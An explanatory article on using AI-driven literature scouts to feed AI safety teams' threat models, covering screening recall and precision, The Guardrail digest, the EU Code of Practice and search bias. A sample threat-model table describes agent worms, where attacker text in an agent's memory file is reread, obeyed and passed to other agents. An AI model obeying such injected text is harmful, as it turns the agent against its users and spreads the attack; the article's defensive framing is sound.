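# Automated literature scouting as an input to safety teams' threat models

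## How published research reaches a safety team's threat model

Automated literature scouting is the use of AI to sort newly published research and pass a small selection to people. AI safety teams, which work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, can use it to help decide what to defend against. Some of what they need to know appears first in research papers, such as a previously unlisted attack or an experiment in which a trusted defence fails. More papers appear than a small team can read, so large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now help choose which ones to pass on.

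A safety team is the people in an organisation who decide which harms from AI systems to guard against, and how. Safety teams work in companies that build AI models and in outside bodies that test them. Large companies divide this work among several roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates oversight of a risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance. Whoever follows the literature probably belongs under support and monitoring, but people in other roles have the power to change a defence, so a paper can reach the team without leading to any change.

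The team's threat model is its working list of what could cause harm, how, and which defences should stop it. Public documents tend to describe threats broadly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a cyberattack tier for any model with a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The defences for that tier include protecting the model's files from theft and checking the identity of users of its advanced hacking abilities.

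A working threat model needs more detailed entries than that. The example below is invented, but the paper in it is real. Mingming Zha and Xiaofeng Wang studied "worms" that spread among AI agents (programs that use tools to carry out tasks on their own). The Guardrail (2026), a weekly digest of safety research, placed their paper fifth for the week of 4 to 10 May 2026.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
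| Threat | Harmful instructions that spread from one AI agent to another |
| Route to harm | An attacker's text enters an agent's memory file; the agent later rereads the file, obeys the text and passes it on to other agents |
| Evidence | Zha and Wang, May 2026: a demonstration of such worms on more than one platform |
| Defence | Agents treat text from memory files as information, never as commands; a filter checks messages between agents |
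| Date last checked | 11 May 2026 |

Each entry is dated because a paper published in July may show that a defence that looked sound in May fails. Without the date, readers can't tell when anyone last checked.

### Why teams automate the search

Much AI research appears first on arXiv, a public server where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Its statistics page, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), lists 2,980,812 submissions from 1991 to 12 March 2026. The rate of new submissions matters more to a safety team than the total. The server's computer science listing, *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026), had 10,471 entries, or roughly 2,400 a week, though some may belong mainly to other fields. At one minute each, reading the abstracts alone would take about forty hours a week, a full-time job for one person.

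Keyword searches shorten the list of papers, but they only work for threats the team can already name. A language model can cheaply check thousands of abstracts against a looser description, such as "anything that might weaken our monitoring of agents", but the team no longer sees the papers the model rejected.

### The steps from a paper to a changed entry

A literature scout is a system that collects new research, scores it with AI and passes a small selection to people. Some designs merge steps, but the order is usually much the same.

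The scout first downloads new papers from chosen sources, often daily, along with their titles and abstracts. The choice of sources and search terms excludes most published research, and later steps cannot recover a paper that the scout never collected.

The scout then gives each paper a relevance score, its estimate of how much the paper bears on the team's work. Typically, a language model receives the title, the abstract and a written description of what the team cares about, and returns a number or a yes or no. Papers below a cut-off go to the discard pile, which nobody reads. Zha and Wang's paper should pass easily if the description mentions attacks on agents, but it might fail if the team wrote the description with only chatbots in mind and never revised it.

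Next, the paper gets a novelty score, which estimates how far it differs from what is already known. The model can judge this from what it learned in training, or the scout can fetch earlier papers for comparison. A paper with a low score can still matter to a threat model. For example, the fourth paper to break a certain defence is hardly novel, but it may be the one that shows the attack working on the kind of system the team runs.

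For each remaining paper, the scout writes a summary, often only a sentence or two. A person then reads the summaries and decides which papers to open, whether the results hold up, and whether they apply to the team's own systems. For the worms, the obvious question is whether the team's agents keep their memory in files at all.

The threat model can change only after that. A paper may justify a new entry, a new route to harm under an existing entry, or less confidence in a defence. It may also justify only a new date in the last row, which is still worth recording so that colleagues can see somebody looked.

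### Counting a scout's mistakes

A scout can err by sending the team a paper irrelevant to its work (a false positive) or by discarding a relevant one (a false negative). For illustration, suppose a scout collects 1,000 papers in a week, and a careful person with unlimited time would judge 50 of them relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the scout | 40 | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
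| Discarded by the scout | 10 (false negatives) | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the scout keeps, in this case 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of the kept papers that are relevant, here 40 out of 60, or about 67%. Accuracy overstates how well the scout performs. The scout made the right decision on 970 of 1,000 papers, or 97%, but discarding every paper would have been correct for 95% of them.

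The team can estimate precision by reading what arrives. Recall is harder to estimate because the ten lost papers are among 940 discarded ones, about one in every 94, and finding them means going through the papers that the scout was meant to spare people from reading. A false positive wastes a few minutes, whereas a false negative may do no harm, if another paper makes the same point a month later, or may leave a threat off the list until somebody exploits it.

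Losses also compound across the steps, even when no single step looks alarming. If collection catches 90% of the relevant papers, relevance scoring keeps 80% of those, and the human reader opens 70% of what remains, the team reads 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the relevant papers.

A fixed-length list also limits recall. If a scout passes on *k* papers and *R* papers are relevant, recall cannot exceed *k*/*R*. With 50 relevant papers and a top-ten list, even perfect ranking gives a recall of only 20%. That may be reasonable for a busy reader, as long as nobody treats the top ten as a survey of the week's threats.

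### The Guardrail, a working scout

The weekly digest that picked out the worm paper comes from a free website of the same name. Its developer introduced the site in a forum post, *The Guardrail*, as a way to stay current without scanning hundreds of abstracts by hand. The code is open, and a small grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, paid for the work.

The site pulls new papers from arXiv every day. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash at the time of the post, labels each paper as relevant or irrelevant to AI safety and sorts it into one of ten areas, such as robustness, governance or agent safety. It also adds more specific tags from a set of 52 and summarizes the abstract in one or two sentences. The developer also tagged the 2025 papers from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, the same way. Once a week, the site emails a top ten ranked by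 significance and novelty.

The Guardrail's archive shows that it reviewed between 664 and 1,352 papers a week from mid-January to the end of March 2026, and 1,215 in one week of April. It selected ten papers every week, which comes to 110 of 9,716, or 1.1%, over the eleven weeks to 29 March. Computer science alone brought in some 2,400 entries a week in January, so the choice of arXiv categories or the relevance filter must exclude much of the field before the weekly count.

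The May digest also includes scores. The top five papers all score 9.0 out of 10 overall and 9.0 for novelty, while their significance scores range from 9 to 10 and their quality scores from 8 to 9. These scores may separate the strongest papers from the weakest, but they give a reader almost no help in choosing among the top five, and the novelty scores give none.

A bigger limitation for a safety team is that The Guardrail scores papers for the field as a whole. By their descriptions, six of the ten papers that week dealt with security or privacy, mostly of AI agents, and none with biological weapons. The list was very useful to a team that defends against agent worms. A team worried about misuse in biology got nothing from it, and could not tell whether no relevant paper had appeared or one had ranked below the top ten. The site handles the steps from collection to summary, but subscribers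 still have to match the results to their own threat models.

The developer acknowledges that the relevance scoring produces false positives and false negatives but gives no rates, and adds that the model "catches most things". This claim about recall may well be true, but checking it requires looking through what the model rejected.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Following the literature is also becoming a regulatory matter for the largest AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, risks of large-scale harm). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that this requirement currently applies to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that the Act is vague about what assessing a risk involves. A Code of Practice, published on 10 July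 2025, supplies the detail. Zacherl (2025) reproduces the final text in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition.

Under Measure 3.1, "Signatories will gather model-independent information relevant to the systemic risk." This is, in effect, whatever a developer can learn without testing its own model. The measure lists eight example methods: literature reviews, web searches, market analyses, reviews of training data, studies of past incidents, forecasts, interviews with experts, and interviews or surveys of the public. The breadth and depth of the search should suit the risk.

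The developer then uses what it gathers to help list the risks that could stem from the model (Measure 2.1), design its tests (Measure 3.2) and model how harm could come about (Measure 3.3). A literature scout could support all three. However, Measure 3.1 sets no minimum recall and doesn't specify whether a person or a machine must do the reading. A developer could cite a weekly top ten as part of its literature review, and the wording doesn't settle whether that would be enough.

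The process is also circular, because developers gather information for each risk they have identified but are supposed to use the same information to compile the list of risks. The Code allows for this by letting the steps overlap and repeat. But a search organised risk by risk will mostly find papers about risks already on the list, which fits with the finding that company frameworks lack processes for unknown risks.

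The timing is also loose. Under Measure 1.3, signatories reassess their overall safety framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. One example the Code gives is a safety measure that has become, or is likely to become, much less effective. A paper showing how to break a defence could therefore prompt an early reassessment, but only if someone at the company reads it.

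The Act is binding, but developers can choose whether to follow the Code or comply by other means. The European Commission states in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Under the Code's terms, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the general-purpose rules on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

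In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reported in December 2026 that the Office had begun enforcement by sending its first formal requests on 24 August, and that it expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55, the part of the Act that covers risk assessment.

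### What kind of evidence exists

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures how a literature scout changed a safety team's threat model, though one may exist inside a company. Outsiders would struggle to run such a study because detailed threat models are rarely public. CSET noted that even under the Code, developers publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions.

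The evidence for and against scouts is therefore indirect. Screening studies measure a model's recall and precision by comparing the papers it selects with those chosen by human reviewers. Many of these studies come from medicine, where reviewers start from a fixed question, whereas a safety team also wants to learn about threats it has not thought of. Novelty benchmarks test whether a model can tell a new idea from a familiar one. Biosecurity and intelligence agencies have long practised horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later, and their record provides evidence about what happens after a warning arrives.

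A team could start collecting direct evidence from its own files by listing the past changes to its threat model that were prompted by published papers. It would then run the scout on everything published in the same weeks and count how many of the papers that prompted changes reach the final selection. The result would probably overstate the scout's performance, because papers that both people and machines missed never prompted a change and so aren't on the list.

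## Choosing sources, starting papers and search terms

A team has three common ways to tell a literature scout what to collect. It can list keywords. It can pick papers it already knows are relevant (seed papers) and follow the citations that connect them to others. Or it can describe its interests in ordinary sentences and have a model compare each new paper with the description. Each approach misses different papers, so combining them makes sense.

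### Keywords and written descriptions

A keyword search usually joins its terms with AND, OR and NOT, as in "agent AND (worm OR virus)". Anyone can rerun it and see why a paper matched, but it finds only papers that use the words the team expected. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of search tools, notes that writing a good query requires anticipating shifts in terminology.

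Neighbouring fields also use different vocabularies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the words in AI safety papers with those in AI ethics papers. Only the safety papers used terms for catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model), while the ethics papers dealt mainly with algorithmic bias, fairness and other social effects. A team that takes its keywords from one field will probably miss much of the other's work on the same systems.

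Achkar, Gollub and Potthast (2026), in *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science*, measured what searches by keyword and by description miss. They gathered 1,212 systematic reviews, papers that try to find all the research on a question, and pooled their roughly 104,000 references. They tried to retrieve each review's references from the pool using only titles and abstracts. For the description search, they used the review's title and stated objective.

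| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' keyword queries, simplified | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| Keyword queries written by GPT-4.1 mini | 29.8% | 9.9% |
| Description, matched by shared words (top 1,000) | 4.1% | 51.2% |
| Description, matched by meaning (top 1,000) | 5.7% | 70.2% |

The experts' original queries probably did better than this, because Achkar and colleagues had to remove features that only work in particular databases. Precision is low in the last two rows partly because a review had about 83 references on average, so typically no more than about 8% of a list of 1,000 papers could be relevant. Matching a description by meaning still found about twice as many relevant papers as the experts' keywords, but it returned a much longer list, which is worthwhile only if a model reads it instead of a person.

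The 9.9% recall for AI-written keywords came from asking a small model once, with no examples. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) reports much higher recall from another small model, GPT-4o-mini, after splitting the task into steps. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks whether a paper's ideas are new, sends 6 to 12 differently worded queries for each paper. It is designed to collect too much at first and filter the results later.

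A written description has weaknesses too. It can go out of date, and it can only find papers in the collection it is applied to, so a search of arXiv misses work published only on a company's website.

### Seed papers and citations

Following citations can turn up relevant papers that a keyword search misses, because two papers can be linked without sharing any terms. A starting paper's reference list leads to older work, so a team watching for new threats mainly needs the newer papers that cite the starting paper.

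Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, tested backward citation searching on 250 computer science papers from June 2025. A language model wrote keyword queries from each paper's full text, and the system then followed the reference lists of the papers those queries found. Recall of the original paper's references rose from below 20% to above 80%, but reaching 80% took a list of up to 10,000 candidates. With the best ranking method, the top 1,000 contained 52% of the references and the top 100 only 22%, so following citations produces a large pool that still needs sorting.

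Citations also reflect who researchers know. Sahu and colleagues found that about 5% of the references led to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with about 2% of the papers chosen by the best AI rankings. A language model they used to judge relevance rated 51% of the human references at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of the AI-ranked papers. The collaborator figures are more reliable, since nobody checked the model's judgments against human ones. If a team's starting papers all come from a few laboratories that cite one another, the search may never find an outside group's work.

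Asking a chatbot for seed papers adds a different bias. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments in which models strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues when they generated reference lists. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) tested six models on more than 1,700 papers about language processing and found that the pattern depends on the purpose of the citation. The models leaned toward highly cited work when citing support for a claim, and toward older work when citing a contrast. A chatbot may therefore miss a highly relevant paper from last month, which may not have any citations yet.

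A team can also start from papers its own organisation has published, an approach that CSET has tried.

### A database grown from 350 papers

A former quantitative trader new to AI safety used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to build a public database of the field's papers since 2020. The entries were meant to be short enough for an AI working on a specific problem to look through them all and choose what to read.

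The builder first asked Claude for as many AI safety papers as it could find and added others from existing lists, which gave about 350. The next step was to collect every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000. Claude then selected the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about AI safety, read them, and recorded a summary, tags, authors and year for each.

The builder warns that the database is biased toward the starting papers and contains too few blog posts and other works without an arXiv version. It is also missing some papers, especially from 2020 and 2021. One reader asked about Transformer Circuits and Distill, two websites that publish research on the inner workings of neural networks. The builder checked and found that the database lacked two Transformer Circuits papers and everything from Distill. The reader added that the arXiv copies of Transformer Circuits papers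 have almost no citations, probably because researchers cite the web versions.

Requiring three citations favours researchers already working in AI safety. A biologist who shows that a chatbot gives useful help with a dangerous experiment might cite one AI safety paper, or none. Lowering the threshold to one would catch more papers like that, along with many irrelevant ones. Even at three, Claude set aside about 5,000 of the 8,000 papers, probably including some relevant ones it was unsure about.

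A team can test its starting papers by having two people choose them separately and running the same search from each list. Suppose the first search finds 3,000 relevant papers and the second finds 2,400, with 1,800 in both. The second search found 60% of the papers the first one found. If it also found 60% of all relevant papers, there are 2,400 / 0.6 = 4,000 of them, and the two searches together found 3,600. The true total is probably higher, because both people will tend to pick well-known papers that lead to the same results.

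### How beliefs shape a search

People often phrase searches to fit what they already believe. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examines the consequences in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way or the other, and the lean was weakly correlated with the person's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

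The correlation rose to 0.34 when 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had searched to confirm a belief, so most of the slant seems unintentional.

Slanted searches then changed people's opinions. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposing phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' average opinions differed by 0.29 standard deviations on crime rates and 1.39 on nuclear energy, with four other topics in between. In another study, 774 people read ChatGPT's answers to opposing queries, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Opinions on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side.

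The effect also extended to people's choices. When 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, 52% of the benefits group chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of the risks group.

Asking people to correct for this themselves had limited success. A second search made no clear difference, though that study had only 130 participants. In a study of 431 people, asking participants to imagine the opposite search before they began roughly halved the gap between groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

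Broader results changed people's beliefs without any effort from the searcher. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot their own question about age and mental ability. Half received an answer written to be as relevant as possible, and half received one that covered several viewpoints. Those given several viewpoints ended up with a more positive view of ageing, averaging 3.98 against 3.40, and found the answers just as useful and relevant. A search engine that mixed broader results into people's own caffeine searches had a similar effect on 193 people, with averages of 4.72 against 4.22.

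These experiments show that beliefs changed, but not that they became more accurate. The topics were also everyday ones that many people have no firm opinion on, and Leung and Urminsky caution that the results may not hold for people with strong views. An engineer may well have strong views about a defence they designed. Even so, a scout can easily run every search in both directions, such as "monitor detects deceptive agent" and "agent evades monitor", and put the results in one list.

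### Delays and unpublished work

Some gaps are in the literature itself, so no query can fill them. For instance, published tests of AI often describe models that newer ones have since replaced. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model family a study named and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints. The preprint figure is less certain because only 36% of preprints named a model family in the title or abstract.

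Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among journal articles published after the model they tested had been superseded, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them. These figures come from model evaluations, many of them medical, so the delay for safety research could be shorter or longer.

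Age is only part of the problem, since researchers often test cheaper models when better ones are available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The study estimated most of the testing dates, though, and the median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that reported a testing date.

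They also estimate that about half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. A team that reads "AI cannot do this" in such an abstract could drop a threat that current models already pose. The team should first check which model the researchers tested, and when.

Companies may never publish some of their research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They found some evidence that publication declined broadly between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and suggested competition and a shift toward products as possible reasons.

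Companies may keep more of their AI models private in future. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while 20% expected a public release.

### Blogs, system cards and other languages

Other work is public but missing from the usual indexes. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, a large open index of research, and had to collect them from the company's website. A scout that relied on OpenAlex alone could have missed the papers of one of the main publishers of safety research, with no sign in its results that they were missing.

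Companies also describe safety tests in system cards, documents they release alongside new models. These can contain evidence that matters directly to a threat model, such as a safeguard that failed in testing. But companies choose what to include, so they may have run tests that a system card leaves out. The scout needs to collect system cards and research blogs directly from the websites that publish them, because citation searches often miss them.

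The loss from searching only in English is harder to estimate. Strauss and colleagues used English search terms and studied only American universities, so a team can't tell from their counts what researchers publish in Chinese or any other language. The team could translate its description into one other language, run it for a month, and have a fluent reader count the relevant papers that the English search missed.

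### Skew in what researchers study

The published record can also distort which threats appear common, because whether a threat gets reported may depend on what kind of threat it is. This is a selection effect. For example, in *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them from commercial security firms. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, and 22 (4%) focused on them.

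Those figures alone don't prove that firms underreport such attacks, which might simply be rare. The researchers therefore looked at APT28, a well-known hacking group that the United States has linked to Russian military intelligence. Independent investigators found that in one of the group's phishing campaigns, civil society made up 21% of the targets, second only to governments at 24%. But only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society, and only two made it a priority.

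Maschmeyer and his co-authors say the gap exists because firms publish these reports largely to market products that activists can't afford. They also connect the gap to the surprise over Russian interference in the 2016 US election, which relied on leaks and social media while threat models focused on infrastructure and espionage. That connection is plausible but hard to prove. Reading more commercial reports would not have fixed the problem, but a different kind of source might have. For example, calls to a digital rights group's helpline showed attacks spread far more widely across the world than the commercial reports did.

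AI safety research, too, covers some topics far more than others. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for safety topics. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills. Keyword counts miss papers that use other words, but even if this one missed nine in ten papers on these threats, they would still make up under 1% of the 18,000.

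Strauss and colleagues counted papers on high-risk uses and problems of deployed AI, including medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. These made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. On misinformation, they counted 8 company papers and 53 university papers. Four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, which a safety team might rely on every day. The search terms were narrow (those for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician"), so the real numbers are probably higher.

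Dropping a few small conferences can also remove much of a subject. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Only 2.5% of the papers come from the three conferences devoted to ethics and society, which, according to the study, are the main venues for research on fairness, accountability and auditing.

A lack of papers is weak evidence that a threat is small. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers focus on harms that are easy to identify, and companies on those that affect regulation or sales. For a neglected threat, a team can run a separate search and add sources such as incident reports or clinicians' accounts. It should label the results of that search so that nobody mistakes the extra papers for a trend.

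### What to write down first

A team should record its choices before it sees any results, when it is less tempted to adjust them to fit. The details that Achkar and colleagues extracted from each review make a good starting list: databases, queries, dates, languages, criteria for including papers, topic, objective, research questions, and whether the reviewers followed citations. For a scout, the team should also record its seed papers and the gaps it already knows about. The invented example below is for a team that defends AI agents against worms.

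| Choice | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How could an attacker's instructions reach our agents or spread between them? |
| Sources | arXiv papers on AI and security; system cards from six companies; four research blogs |
| Dates and languages | From 1 January 2025; English and Chinese |
| Description | "Any way to make an AI agent obey text from a file, website or message, and any test of a defence against this" |
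| Keywords | Each search in two directions: "defence blocks injected instructions" and "injected instructions bypass defence" |
| Seed papers | Two lists of 15, chosen separately by two people |
| Citation rule | Collect any paper that cites at least one seed |
| Leave out | Attacks that need physical access to the hardware |
| Known gaps | Other companies' unpublished tests; attacks that victims never report |
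| Owner and next review | Name of one person; three months from the start |

When the team changes an entry, it should keep the old version and the date of the change. Otherwise, the extra papers found by a keyword added in June may be mistaken for a surge of research in July.

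## Scoring relevance and measuring what is discarded

Once a scout has collected its papers, a language model scores them against the team's written criteria. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) describes a program that gives the model a checklist so that it assesses every criterion in a fixed order. The model keeps a paper only if it meets all the inclusion criteria and none of the exclusion criteria, and it outputs a confidence score from 0 to 1.

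A team that defends AI agents against worms might require papers to cover agents that read outside text and to either report an attack or test a defence. It is often unclear from the abstract whether a paper meets both requirements. A model that has to answer yes or no may then reject a paper only because its abstract doesn't describe the system under attack. The team can avoid this by letting the model answer "unclear" and keeping those papers.

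Models screen papers better when the prompt states the review's criteria. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 openly available models on papers from a real review, using F2, a score that combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. Asking whether a paper met the inclusion criteria, instead of asking a generic question, improved the average F2 by 17%. Asking about the exclusion criteria as well raised the gain to 28.8%. Adding example papers to the prompt did not help on average.

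### Choosing a threshold

Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, had three small models rate each paper on a numerical scale instead of answering yes or no. A team that uses such scores has to choose the threshold for keeping a paper. A lower threshold raises recall but also lets in more irrelevant papers.

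In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) reanalysed a study in which ChatGPT-4 scored papers for two software engineering reviews. They suggest giving a missed relevant paper ten times the weight of an irrelevant one that is kept, unless the people affected choose another ratio. The last column below uses that ratio, counting each irrelevant paper kept as 1 and each relevant paper missed as 10.

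| Review | Keep scores of | Relevant, kept | Relevant, missed | Needless, kept | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (134 papers) | 4 or more | 50 | 14 | 35 | 175 |
| First | 5 or more | 48 | 16 | 17 | 177 |
| Second (448 papers) | 4 or more | 128 | 20 | 68 | 268 |
| Second | 5 or more | 113 | 35 | 27 | 377 |

In the second review, the lower threshold kept 15 more relevant papers and 41 more irrelevant ones, or 2.7 irrelevant papers for each relevant one. It is therefore the better choice if missing a relevant paper is more than 2.7 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one. In the first review, it kept nine more irrelevant papers for each additional relevant one, so the two thresholds are almost equally good if missing a relevant paper is ten times as bad as reading an irrelevant one. Accuracy is higher at the higher threshold in both reviews, because it counts the two kinds of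 error equally.

In the second review, the higher threshold missed 35 papers, but only 4 still counted as lost evidence after full-text screening.

The right ratio for a safety team depends on the threat. If a needless paper takes three minutes to dismiss, a ratio of ten to one means treating a missed paper as equivalent to half an hour of wasted reading. That seems reasonable for one more demonstration of a familiar attack, but far too low for the first paper to break a defence the team relies on. A team could therefore set lower thresholds for its most severe threats and for those that few researchers study. It can't lower every threshold very far, though, because the lists would get longer and people tend to skim long lists.

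The team also has to decide what happens to a paper when the model returns an unusable answer. Madeyski and colleagues recommend keeping the paper so that a person sees it. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, instead set their program to treat an unreadable answer as a rejection. In a scout, that setting would let a technical fault discard papers without anyone noticing.

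### People and models on the same 1,131 papers

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compares how people and models screened papers for a review of how people interpret gaze, such as eye contact or looking away. The subject is far from AI safety, but the judgments are similar, because a paper can mention eye tracking without studying what a look means, or study what a look means without using the expected words.

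The review's lead author first removed 4,160 of 5,291 papers by title alone. The lead then screened all 1,131 that remained, and four trained psychology students divided the same papers among themselves. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models made seven complete passes in March 2026. All the screeners used the same criteria and could answer "unclear", which counted as keeping the paper. The lead later read 859 papers in full and judged 316 of them eligible.

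| Screener | Share of papers kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Four students | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 papers | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, same procedure repeated | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, ten papers at a time | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all papers at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of about 100 | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 | 63.1% | 77.2% |
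| Gemini 3, all papers at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

Neither the people nor the models found all 316 relevant papers. GPT-5.4 found as many as the people did when it received about 100 papers at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro found slightly more but kept over half of all the papers it was given. Keeping more papers did not guarantee higher recall, since Gemini 3 kept the most and still missed more relevant papers than the people did.

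Both models that received all the papers in one file found only about two thirds of the eligible ones. The researchers did not vary file size on its own, so they can't say it caused the drop. Still, a team that sends its scout a whole week of papers in one request should check whether the scout finds more with smaller batches.

The human results are also an imperfect standard. The lead and the students agreed on only 72.8% of the papers, about as often as GPT-5.4 agreed with each of them. The lead also made the final eligibility judgments alone, which may have favoured the lead's earlier choices.

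### The same model on different days

The two GPT-5.4 runs that used files of about 100 papers each had the same prompt, files and paper order, and took place one day apart. Their recall was almost identical, at 82.6% and 82.9%, but they disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 papers. Of the 316 eligible papers, both runs kept 247, only the first kept 14, only the second kept 15, and both missed 40. So 29 eligible papers, about 9%, would have reached a reader on one day but not the other.

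Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so some variation is normal. Figalová and colleagues also could not rule out that the company had changed the system overnight without announcing it.

Other setups vary less. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025) reports highly consistent decisions from GPT-4o. Yamoah and colleagues trained a small model on one review's decisions and got identical answers from three runs, but they also describe a setting that always picks the most probable next word, which would make the runs identical anyway. A consistent model can still make mistakes. Their model found 31 of 34 relevant papers, and running it again would miss the same three.

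### Papers that every screener rejected

The recall figures in the gaze study are probably too high, because the lead checked the full text only of papers that at least one of four screeners had kept. The screeners were the lead, the students, the first GPT-5.4 run in files and the Gemini 3 run in files. Nobody read the full text of the 209 papers that all four rejected, so any eligible papers among them are absent from the 316 and don't count as missed.

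If 20 of the 209 were eligible, the true total would be 336 and the lead's recall would fall from 82.9% to 78%. The 20 is hypothetical, but there is some evidence that the number isn't zero. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the 209, and when the researchers rechecked them, they found that 11 were clearly off topic but two should have gone on to full reading.

The overlap check from the previous section suggests that the count of 316 eligible papers is nearly complete. The students found 212 of the 262 eligible papers that the lead found, or 81%, and 260 in all. If they also found 81% of all eligible papers, the total would be about 321, five more than the count. But this estimate assumes that the lead and the students made unrelated mistakes, and everyone is likely to miss a paper with a vague abstract.

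A safety team makes the same error if it estimates recall only from papers that somebody forwarded. A second scout helps, but the estimate still omits papers that both scouts reject.

### Why other studies report higher recall

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports much better results. Its system, otto-SR, found 96.7% of the relevant papers among 32,357 citations from five reviews, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. The human figure is close to the one in the gaze study, so the AI result is the one that stands out.

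Results elsewhere vary widely. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) covers five reviews in which two models reached recall of 90–100% and a third 77–89%. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025) used 119,695 records from 23 Cochrane reviews, which are medical reviews with strict standards. The best pairings of model and prompt had recall of 76–100% but precision of at most 9.6%. One model in AgentSLR, an automated review system covered later, reached 72%.

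Much of this is probably due to how sharply the reviewers defined their criteria. A medical review typically specifies the patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and type of study, and most abstracts state these things. The criterion in the gaze review was whether a paper treated gaze as socially meaningful, which takes interpretation to judge.

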